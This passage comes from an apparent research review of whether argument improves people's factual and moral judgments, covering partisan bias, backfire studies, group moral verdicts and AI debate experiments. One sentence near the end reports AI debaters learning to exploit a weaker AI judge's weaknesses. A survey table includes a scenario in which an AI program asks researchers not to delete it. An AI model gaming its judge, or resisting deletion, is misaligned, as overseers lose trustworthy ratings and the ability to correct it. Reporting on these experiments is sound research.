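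An experiment that the economist Michael Thaler published in 2024 avoids the problem by making both possible messages equally surprising. People first estimated a politically charged quantity, such as a crime figure, so that they thought the true number was equally likely to be higher or lower than their estimate. They were then told that it was higher or that it was lower, by a source that either always told the truth or always gave the wrong answer, and judged which kind of source it was. Because they thought both answers were equally likely, they had no reason to expect either message more from one kind of source than the other, so the message should not have changed how much they trusted the source. Yet people put more trust in messages that favoured their party, on topics that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

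This is better evidence of motive than the table experiments, because prior belief cannot easily explain it. But it depends on people's reported estimates being their true midpoints. A person who says 100 but privately suspects the figure is higher would have an honest reason to trust the message "higher".

### When the right answer is easy to see

Whether the bias comes from motives or expectations, it should have less effect when the evidence is easy to interpret. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this by showing British participants a table about whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. They measured political outlook on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers respect for authority, conservatism and traditional values, and compared people with unusually high scores to people with unusually low ones.

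Participants answered once using the raw numbers, and again after the researchers had added percentages to the table.

| Authoritarianism score | What the table showed | Right with raw numbers | Right with percentages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Extremism rose (fits their outlook) | 64% | 64% |
| High | Extremism fell (conflicts with it) | 31% | 62% |
| Low | Extremism fell (fits their outlook) | 66% | 87% |
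| Low | Extremism rose (conflicts with it) | 47% | 74% |

The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers shrank from 33 points to 2 among high scorers and from 19 to 13 among low scorers. Each row contains only about 40 people. Everyone saw the table twice, and no group saw it the second time without help, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Less direct help reduced the bias less. In an earlier experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues wrote out the calculation, including the percentages, in a paragraph below the table. More people got the answer right, but the bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because many people skipped the paragraph. In a 2020 study by Baker and colleagues, tables with a more obvious difference between the numbers also raised accuracy, but people still had to work out that they should compare proportions, and most of the bias remained.

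Visual aids don't always reduce bias. Yu and Opfer drew the numbers as coloured lines of equal length so that people could compare proportions by eye. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, but the gain was about the same for questions about a skin cream as for questions about a handgun ban. In a 2017 study by Dieckmann and colleagues, people read a forecast that allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were more likely, while people less favourable to guns tended to think the lower ones were. Adding a curve that showed the middle values as the most likely greatly reduced this difference.

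Adding percentages makes an answer more demonstrable in Laughlin's sense, because a person who is wrong can recognise the right answer at a glance. People's judgments on political topics may be biased partly because the evidence is usually hard to read, as well as because they care who wins. That would also explain why groups with shared political views still improved their numerical estimates in the partisan-crowds experiment, where each person had only an average to read.

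### Do arguments backfire?

The bottom row of Omar's table is a stronger claim than biased weighting. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that, after reading a correction, conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. If this were common, giving people good arguments would often be worse than giving them none.

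The backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it, does not seem to be common. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrected false beliefs on 52 issues, which they chose because backfire seemed likely. No correction backfired. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen other studies from 2013 to 2023 that did not find the effect, several of them by the researchers who first reported it.

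Tone is one exception. New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* describes experiments that gave each participant counterarguments written for that person's own most deeply held issue. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made their views more extreme. A listener who concludes from an insult that the speaker is hostile has less reason to trust whatever else the speaker says. In a heated discussion, that could matter as much as the quality of the arguments. Conversations between people and AI systems about conspiracy beliefs, discussed later in this report, also test whether tailored arguments change firmly held views.

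In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock goes further, arguing that when people on opposite sides receive the same information, both sides move in the direction it points, and by about the same amount. They still disagree afterwards because they started far apart, as Eva and Omar did.

Parallel movement is much harder to establish than the absence of backfire. If Omar discounted every unwelcome study by half, his belief would still rise with each one, and an experiment like Wood and Porter's would show no backfire. To test for parallel movement, researchers have to compare how far each side moved, and the result depends on the scale they use. Eva and Omar gave the study identical weight, but Eva moved 12 percentage points and Omar 23, because Eva had less room to move. Comparing percentage points would wrongly suggest that supporters of the charge were harder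 to persuade. Comparing small movements also takes very large samples, and imprecise estimates can look alike even when the true movements differ.

Coppock's claim and Thaler's result may both be roughly right. An average reader may trust a hostile source a little less and still be influenced by what it reports. Both sides would then shift in the same direction by similar amounts, and a survey experiment could easily miss the small difference between them.

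### How much does identity slow correction?

The size of the bias varies widely between experiments. Gustafsson and colleagues report that in a study by Lind and colleagues on the effects of taking in refugees, people read the table correctly 69% of the time when the right answer fitted their beliefs and 51% when it didn't. The largest gaps, such as the 45 points in the original handgun experiment, compare people well to the left of centre with people well to the right on one very divisive issue. Stagnaro and colleagues' 9 points is a better estimate for Americans in general, because it comes from a representative sample and covers five issues.

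A gap of 9 points would slow correction without preventing it. Suppose a good argument persuades 40% of the people who are wrong and would welcome being corrected, but only 31% of those who would not. Both groups become more accurate, and a second good argument will persuade more people in each. This is only an illustration, because misreading a table is not the same as refusing to change one's mind. However, none of the large experiments suggests that identity commonly reduces the correction rate to zero.

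Some of the resistance may come after people have accepted the facts. In 2019, Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters better informed without making them like him less. In four experiments published the same year, Martin Bisgaard found that partisans accepted new facts about the economy but changed their minds about who deserved the credit or blame. An opponent of the driving charge might likewise accept that traffic fell and decide that a new tram line was responsible. That could be an evasion or a sensible question about causes. The opponent may also object to the cameras and never have cared much about traffic, in which case learning that traffic fell gives them no reason to change sides.

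Selective checking might even be useful in a mixed group. Kahan and colleagues tested people alone, and each person had a reason to check only the answer they disliked. If liberals and conservatives had read the handgun table together, one side would have had a reason to look for the mistake in the shortcut, whichever answer it gave. Once they had found it, they could have shown the others that the figures were 75% and 84%. Mercier and Sperber describe this division of labour, which depends on the other side being willing to look at an opponent's calculation.

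## Does arguing about moral questions improve moral judgments?

It is hard to tell whether arguing improves moral judgments, because nobody can check whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend the way they can check the percentages in a table of crime figures. Psychologists also disagree about how often arguments on such questions change minds at all. Experiments on moral discussion mostly record whether people changed their judgments, whether they agreed on a verdict, or whether they still held that verdict in private, and none of these measures shows that the new judgment is better than the old one.

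### Do moral arguments change minds?

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgments through intuition and emotion, and reason afterwards to justify them. He compared expecting a rebuttal to change someone's moral view to wagging a dog's tail by hand to make the dog happy. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong, giving nine reasons each on average. The experimenter rebutted every reason, for example by pointing out that there would be no child and that nobody would find out, but most people kept their judgment.

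Mercier and Sperber partly accept this view in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They agree that people who reason alone about right and wrong mostly look for excuses. In an experiment from the 1970s, students chose between two old comedies playing on separate televisions. A person sat in front of each screen, and one of them wore metal braces that suggested a disability. Students tended to choose whichever film let them sit next to the person without braces. When both screens showed the same film, so students could not use their taste in comedy as an excuse, they avoided the person with braces much less often.

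Mercier and Sperber disagree with Haidt about how people respond to others' reasons. They think that good moral arguments do persuade, but that refusing to give way can still be reasonable. Someone who cannot answer a climate sceptic may rightly trust that climate scientists could, and someone may have a sound intuition about incest that is hard to put into words. Mercier and Sperber also expect arguments to work better on questions a community hasn't settled, such as what the police should do about local crime, because people can change their minds on these without being marked as outsiders.

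This defence is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If people change their minds, the argument worked, and if they don't, they may have had good reasons they could not express. Experiments therefore have to show that arguments change moral judgments often enough to matter.

The results so far are mixed. *The power of moral arguments* (Mercier, Castelain and colleagues, 2017) describes three studies. In one, arguments changed people's minds about some emotionally charged moral questions. In the other two, discussing moral questions had no consistent effect on people's judgments. The difference may be because researchers can choose a strong argument to present, while people in a conversation may never think of it.

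An argument also has to start from something the listener already accepts. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway people of any political outlook, and conservatives could also be swayed by arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. Jansson and Strimling suggest that this helps explain why public opinion on moral questions has become more liberal. If they are right, a position can become more popular because more people accept the premises of its arguments than those of the opposing arguments, whether or not those premises are true.

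In *Can arguments change minds?*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes points out that people weigh an argument only after it has caught their attention and they have decided that its source is worth listening to. A supporter of abortion rights may never come across the best case against abortion, or may see who wrote it and stop reading. Experimenters remove both obstacles by giving an argument to people who have agreed to read it, so their results probably overstate how often moral arguments persuade people in everyday life. Dutilh Novaes also finds no conclusive evidence that arguing about questions of value reliably leads to better answers.

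### Children and the broken cups

Moral questions have no answer key, but researchers can study children on questions that adults agree about. The psychologist Jean Piaget told children two stories. In one, John opens a door and unknowingly knocks over a tray, breaking six cups. In the other, David climbs on a chair to take some sweets while his mother is out, and breaks one cup. When Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen repeated the experiment, most nine-year-olds said that John was naughtier, presumably because he had broken more cups. Adults choose David, since John did nothing wrong. Leman and Duveen then had pairs of children with different views discuss the stories. Mercier and Sperber report that after discussion, these pairs were five times more likely to choose David than John.

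This is the closest thing in moral psychology to "truth wins", because the minority view usually prevailed and adults consider it correct. The result may not extend far beyond similar cases. The child who chose David could give a short explanation that the other child could follow: John could not have known about the tray. Once both children agree that blame depends on what a person knew or intended, the question is close to an intellective task. Adults who argue about abortion or assisted dying often disagree about which considerations count, so neither side has a similar explanation to offer.

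### Can a single case change a principle?

People may also revise their moral views without hearing an argument, if they notice that two of those views conflict. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested this with the principle that in life-or-death situations one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree strongly with this principle but reject what it implies in the Transplant dilemma, where someone could kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients.

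In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. The last story was Transplant for some people and an unrelated story for the rest. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider without numbers, which made their answers hard to remember later. People who had judged Transplant agreed with the principle less. About six hours later, 67 of the participants rated it again, and the difference was still there.

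In the second experiment, some people didn't rate the principle until they returned, so nobody had prompted them to connect it with the dilemma. Horne and colleagues measured the effect as the chance that a randomly chosen person who had not read Transplant would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had, with 50% meaning no difference. The chance was 82% when people rated the principle immediately and 67% when they rated it only after the delay. The groups had only about 30 people each, and nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the evidence that people revised their views comes from comparing groups.

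Horne and colleagues conclude that people noticed the conflict and restored consistency. Consistency is one standard for judging improvement when no answer can be proved. But someone could also become consistent by keeping the principle and deciding that the doctor should operate, and the experiment can't show which change would be right.

Horne and colleagues also mention that people who read the principle by itself may not have considered that "whatever means necessary" includes killing an innocent person. If so, they learned from the dilemma what they had been agreeing to, and their later ratings were better informed.

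### The order of the cases

The same result can also be described, less flatteringly, as people's moral views depending on what they have just read. If so, people who read the same cases in a different order would end up with different views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that such order effects were about as large in professional philosophers as in other people.

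They followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read two stories in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

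People gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it after Push or a similar story. Order mattered much less for Push, which averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Only 24% of people gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first, so whether someone saw a moral difference between the two acts depended partly on the order.

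Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to reduce the effect of story order by making people think. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the story. They spent about twice as long on each story, and 39% of them rated the two acts equally, compared with 54% of the others. Reflection changed their answers, but the order of the stories influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

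The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, knew these dilemmas well or said they already had a stable opinion about them. Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In a separate question about a disaster, 79% chose a risky rescue plan when the options were worded as how many people would die, and 32% chose it when the same options were worded as how many would be saved. Later studies have confirmed that order influences philosophers' judgments, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

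An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who reads Push first may realise that diverting the boxcar also kills a person who would otherwise have lived, and judge Switch more harshly for that good reason. If that explains the effect, people who have read both stories should end up with the same views, whatever the order. In 2012, among philosophers who had read both stories, 62% endorsed a general principle that distinguishes the two acts after one order and 46% after the other. But in the later experiment the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Order clearly affects people's judgments of particular cases, but it is uncertain whether it also affects the principles they endorse afterwards.

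### Public verdicts and private opinions

A group can also agree on a moral judgment that its members do not hold. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), people judged moral dilemmas privately, then agreed on judgments in groups of four or five, then judged the dilemmas privately again. Each dilemma described someone who broke a moral rule to benefit more people. Accepting this counts as utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

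In one of the dilemmas, which appears in Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. The journalist ignores it because publishing it would destroy a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. The question is whether that was acceptable.

The groups' verdicts were more utilitarian than the judgments their members gave privately before and after the discussion. The private judgments did not change. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people consented to a verdict they did not necessarily accept personally. Someone who saw only the group verdicts would wrongly conclude that discussion had made these people more utilitarian.

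Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that breaking a moral rule is stressful and that sharing the decision makes it less so. When they repeated the experiment online, they found that people were less anxious during and after the discussion. But if lower anxiety makes people more willing to accept rule-breaking, their second private judgments should also have become more utilitarian. Shared responsibility may explain the result better, since it ends when each person has to answer alone.

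Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, found a similar shift. They asked 221 people to decide on ten dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups. The groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian one.

If most people already accepted the acts, majority rule alone could produce such a gap without anyone changing their mind. However, Curseu and colleagues found that majority influence did not significantly affect the groups' choices, while minority dissent made those choices more utilitarian.

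### Why would a group accept more harm?

Groups may give more utilitarian verdicts because they care more about the consequences, care less about the rule, or are more willing to act rather than do nothing. The usual dilemmas cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each would make a group more likely to approve of breaking a rule for a greater benefit.

Researchers can tell them apart by varying the dilemmas. In a model that Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, a person follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow the moral rule with probability N. If neither decides the matter, they refuse to act with probability I. When a rule forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the chance of approving it is

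C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The table illustrates this with invented figures. An individual has C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, and each of the other rows changes one of these numbers.

| | Rule forbids acting, acting does more good | Rule forbids acting, acting does more harm | Rule requires acting, acting does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Cares more about consequences (C = 0.4) | 55% | 15% | 85% |
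| Cares less about rules (N = 0.25) | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Is readier to act (I = 0.25) | 50% | 30% | 90% |

In the left-hand column, which covers the usual dilemmas, all three changes make approval more common. In the middle column, approval falls if the group cares more about consequences and rises with the other two changes. The right-hand column distinguishes those two changes, because a group that cares less about rules will also be less likely to act when a rule requires it.

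A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used computational modelling to test these three explanations. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ in their sensitivity to moral rules or their general reluctance to act. This counts against the idea that people in groups feel freer to break moral rules.

A utilitarian would see paying more attention to consequences as better reasoning, but someone who believes that it is wrong to kill one person to save five would say that the group had become more likely to make a serious mistake. Arguments about consequences may also have an advantage in discussion, as arguments for higher awards did in the mock juries. It takes one sentence to say that five lives are more than one, but it is much harder to explain why a person has a right not to be sacrificed. If they do have this advantage,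 groups would hear more about consequences whether or not consequences matter more.

### Who brings a divided group together?

Groups that disagree sharply about a moral question can still reach a compromise. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied this with live event audiences of 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. People rated how acceptable certain acts were from 0 to 10 and how confident they were. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating or report that they could not. In Buenos Aires, people privately rated the acts again afterwards.

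The Buenos Aires audience considered four scenarios, one adapted from the story about Julie and Mark. In another, parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the whole family. For each scenario, at least a third of participants initially chose 0 or 10.

Groups were less likely to agree when their members' ratings were further apart. They were more likely to agree if the member in the middle was confident and the members at the extremes were not. The middle member's opinion also had the most influence on the group's rating, especially if that member was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays" and suggest that they act as mediators. People in the middle are usually less sure than those at the extremes, but 29% of people who gave a rating of 5 reported a confidence of 8 or more.

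Mediation does not always make a group more moderate. If three people give ratings of 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3 but the middle rating is 9, so the group becomes more extreme if it settles near 9. The average private rating in a group became more extreme after 41% of the discussions and more moderate after 43%, although the shifts towards moderation were larger.

The table compares ratings before, during and after discussion in Buenos Aires. Spread is the standard deviation of the private ratings. The group ratings come only from groups that agreed.

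| Scenario | Average before | Average group rating | Average in private afterwards | Spread before | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex once | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Parents smother a baby to save the family | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| A couple ends a pregnancy at 20 weeks | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Researchers delete an AI program that asks them not to | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

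Private opinions across the audience were about as spread out after the discussions as before, even though many groups had agreed on a rating. Within groups that agreed, people moved towards one another. When Navajas and colleagues predicted where a person at one extreme would end up in these groups, the starting opinion of the person at the other extreme carried about a third of the weight, compared with almost none in groups that did not agree. People who were already willing to move would also have found it easier to agree, so this does not prove that agreeing changed people's minds.

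To see how much people change their answers without discussion, Navajas and colleagues had 98 students rate the scenarios twice, with a quiz about city populations in between. Only 13% of those with extreme views changed them, compared with 46% after a discussion.

Keshmirian and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in private judgments. They looked for a shift towards utilitarian answers, while Navajas and colleagues looked for movement in any direction. If some people become more utilitarian and others less, the overall share of utilitarian answers can stay the same. Keshmirian and colleagues also asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether an act was acceptable, and a person can move from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale without changing that answer.

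People in Buenos Aires also became more confident after the discussions, including those whose groups had failed to agree. Nobody can say whether their added confidence was justified on these questions.

### What if people see only the verdicts of others?

Some of the change in people's moral judgments after a discussion may come from learning what others think rather than from the arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of learning others' judgments without their reasons. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one, a person had not told their partner about being a millionaire.

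The 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain the users on each side had sounded, and some saw both. A control group instead chose a topic for each dilemma. Everyone then judged the dilemmas and rated their confidence again. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept it and became more confident.

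| What people saw | Judgments weakened | Judgments strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How divided people were | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The right-hand column excludes judgments that people had already given the highest confidence rating, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

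Among people who saw only how divided Reddit users were, judgments weakened in 27% of cases when most users disagreed with them and in 8% when most agreed. When people also saw how certain each side sounded, the other side's certainty made no clear difference, but they were less likely to waver if their own side sounded certain. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority hold on to a sound view, but could equally protect a mistaken one.

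Other people's verdicts can be evidence, but they don't indicate what a person may have overlooked. Still, about a fifth of the 458 participants who left meaningful comments mentioned learning, reflection or insight. Chen and colleagues warn that such comments cannot show that the revised judgments were better.

Students in Navajas and colleagues' control group never saw one another's ratings, so the comparison with them shows the combined effect of hearing arguments and learning what others think. To isolate the effect of the arguments, researchers would need another group whose members exchange only their ratings. Chen and colleagues did not compare their displays with arguments, so their study does not show which would have moved people more.

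### When a whole country changes its mind

The strongest example of moral argument that Mercier and Sperber give is the campaign to abolish the British slave trade. In the late eighteenth century, Britain dominated the transatlantic slave trade, and slave traders claimed that captives were better off than they had been in Africa. The Quakers and other campaigners pointed out that the trade contradicted the Christianity and love of liberty that British people took pride in. Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around England to collect evidence. In Parliament, William Wilberforce used the other side's own claims against it. When a defender of slavery wrote that enslaved people had more children when their work was easier, Wilberforce replied that if owners were less brutal, the enslaved population would sustain itself and nobody would need the trade. In 1792, three quarters of the House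 of Commons voted for gradual abolition, and in 1807 both houses voted to abolish the trade.

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that economics and international politics also played a part, and we can't tell from a single historical case how much the arguments contributed. But some of the dispute was about facts, such as what happened on the ships, and Clarkson's evidence left people better informed about them.

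The campaigners also exposed an inconsistency. Thomas Jefferson faced a similar one, because he wrote that all men are created equal but owned nearly two hundred slaves. He found reasons to oppose immediate emancipation, including the claim that Black people were inferior. That false and cruel belief made his views more consistent with each other. George Washington and Benjamin Franklin, who also owned slaves, freed theirs.

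Almost everyone now regards abolition as moral progress, but not because people changed their minds, agreed on the new view or sincerely held it. For most of European history, people agreed that slavery was acceptable, and many sincerely believed it. If the slave traders had won the argument, a survey of private opinion would also have found changed minds, public agreement and sincere belief.

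## When AI systems argue, does the true side win?

People usually argue for what they believe, so the winning side in a public dispute may have won because it had better arguments or because its supporters knew more or tried harder. An AI system will usually argue for whichever side researchers assign to it, so they can keep the arguer the same and change only whether its claim is true. This directly tests whether true claims have an advantage.

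### Debate and consultancy

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Human ratings of AI answers will mislead training if the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. Debate is meant to help because each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

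Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge can question the system. They assign the consultant the right answer about half the time. Consultancy represents the ordinary situation in which someone rates an AI system's answer without hearing the case against it.

### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views of the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. They judged whether a claim was true before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), which could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448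 with two.

| Judges' prior views | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64%, 71% | 63%, 56% |
| Sceptical | 62%, 69% | 59%, 64% |
| All | 63%, 70% | 61%, 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 5 points, which could be due to chance. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, presumably because a general attitude to the pandemic has little bearing on questions such as how well a cloth mask works.

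In the consultancy sessions, the same model argued sometimes for the truth and sometimes against it. When it disagreed with a judge who was wrong, it changed the judge's mind in 62 of 83 sessions (75%). When it disagreed with a judge who was right, it still misled the judge in 71 of 140 (51%). True claims therefore had an advantage even without an opponent to challenge false ones.

### Little-known science

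*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for research and then lost interest because the technology was not viable.

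Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, argued for the two statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. One pointed out that the airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Unless the judge already knows about Concorde, they have to choose between two confident assertions.

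The experiments with human judges had 507 participants in total. Carro and colleagues balanced the number of people who began with right and wrong general beliefs about the subject, to see whether debate could mislead people as well as correct them. Among the 92 judges who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

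Random changes of mind are very unlikely to explain the gain from debate. If right and wrong judges had been equally likely to switch, a gain of that size would have required about 94% of them to switch (0.163/(1 − 2 × 0.413)). Only 23 of the 92 judges (25%) switched, 19 of them to the right answer.

The published figures for both studies also give the correction and corruption rates.

| Study and set-up | Right before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Right after |
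|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63% | 45% | 15% | 70% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61% | 46% | 31% | 60% |
| Little-known science, debate | 41% | 35% | 11% | 58% |
| Little-known science, consultancy | 51% | 41% | 44% | 49% |

Judges who started out right were at least twice as likely to abandon their answer after consultancy as after debate, but debate corrected no more of the judges who started out wrong. In a debate, someone always argues for the answer the judge already holds, so a judge who is right but can't say why gets help against a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. On the COVID-19 claims, the share of wrong judges that consultancy corrected was much larger than the share of right judges it misled, but accuracy still fell slightly because most judges had started out right.

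Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. In the science experiment, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

The result has several limitations. Judges in the science experiment still did poorly after reading a debate. They got 53 of 92 questions right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The 9-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance with groups of this size. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. When 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. That could also be chance, so it is uncertain whether what people learn from a debate carries over to other questions.

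Companies have released stronger models since these experiments, and greater skill at arguing could help judges or mislead them. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and others found that judges reached more accurate conclusions when the debaters were more persuasive. The debaters could quote from a text the judges had not read, so debate gave the judges new information. In 2026, Wells and others trained debaters with a weaker AI system as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

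### Should judges talk to each other?

Discussion helps people solve logic problems, but it did not improve judges' accuracy after a debate in a study by Carro and colleagues. The 127 participants read a debate, answered, and then joined a typed discussion of three to ten minutes in groups of two to four. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, which resembles the "illusion of effective discussion" that Silver and Mellers described.

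The judges had all read the same debate, so they probably had few new reasons to offer one another. Talking with two AI systems, each arguing for one of the statements, did not reliably improve a human judge's accuracy either. It went from 54% after the debate to 57% after the discussion.

Combining judges' answers without discussion worked better. Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 in all, and counted their votes. Under majority rule, groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are statistically significant, but the two rules differ by two groups out of 72.

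The debates produced most of this gain. Across the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right 59% of the time after a debate. A majority of three such people judging independently would be right 63% of the time, very close to what the groups achieved. As Condorcet showed, voting adds a little accuracy when most judges are more likely to be right than wrong, and the debates had raised individual accuracy from just under half to just over half.

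### AI systems as judges

Developers often use AI systems instead of people to rate answers during training, so it matters whether AI judges benefit from debate too. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person with a particular background and set of beliefs. After a debate, it was right about 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, improved its accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 68% of the time when the true side opened the debate and 27% when the false side did.

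Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, which left little room to see their answers change. The researchers therefore instructed each judge to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about a subject. They built panels in which judges with one belief outnumbered those with the other by one. After reading a debate, the judges exchanged arguments for three rounds and each answered again.

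In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who held the minority answer after the debate were more likely to change it during discussion than judges in the majority (25% versus 8%). The gap was larger when the panel had to reach agreement (54% versus 5%). Both differences are statistically significant. Forcing agreement also significantly reduced the panels' accuracy, from 49% to 44%.

Whether minority judges switched more often when they were wrong or when they were right depended on the panel. If truth had an advantage in these discussions, those who were wrong should have switched more often.

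| Panel | Minority judges with the right belief who switched | Minority judges with the wrong belief who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from several models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from several models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The gap in the top row is not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that falsehood wins in uniform panels, but it gives no sign that truth wins either. The reversal in mixed panels is significant for panels of seven but not for panels of three. Discussion also significantly raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven, from 58% to 64%. Uniform panels of seven fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance.

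Mixed panels may have done better because different models make different mistakes. However, their judges were also told to answer as people of different backgrounds, and some models adopted their assigned false belief less fully than others, which makes a judge easier to correct. Carro and colleagues add that all the judges were told both to keep to an assigned view and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so some of the switching may reflect how a model resolved that conflict.

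### An AI system arguing alone

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people believed a conspiracy theory much less after discussing it with an AI system that argued against it. Such people might be expected to be hard to persuade, since their beliefs often conflict with what officials and experts say. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. In the study, 1,290 American adults described a theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4 and rated their confidence again. Average confidence started at about 82.

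| What changed in the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original method) | 10.9 |
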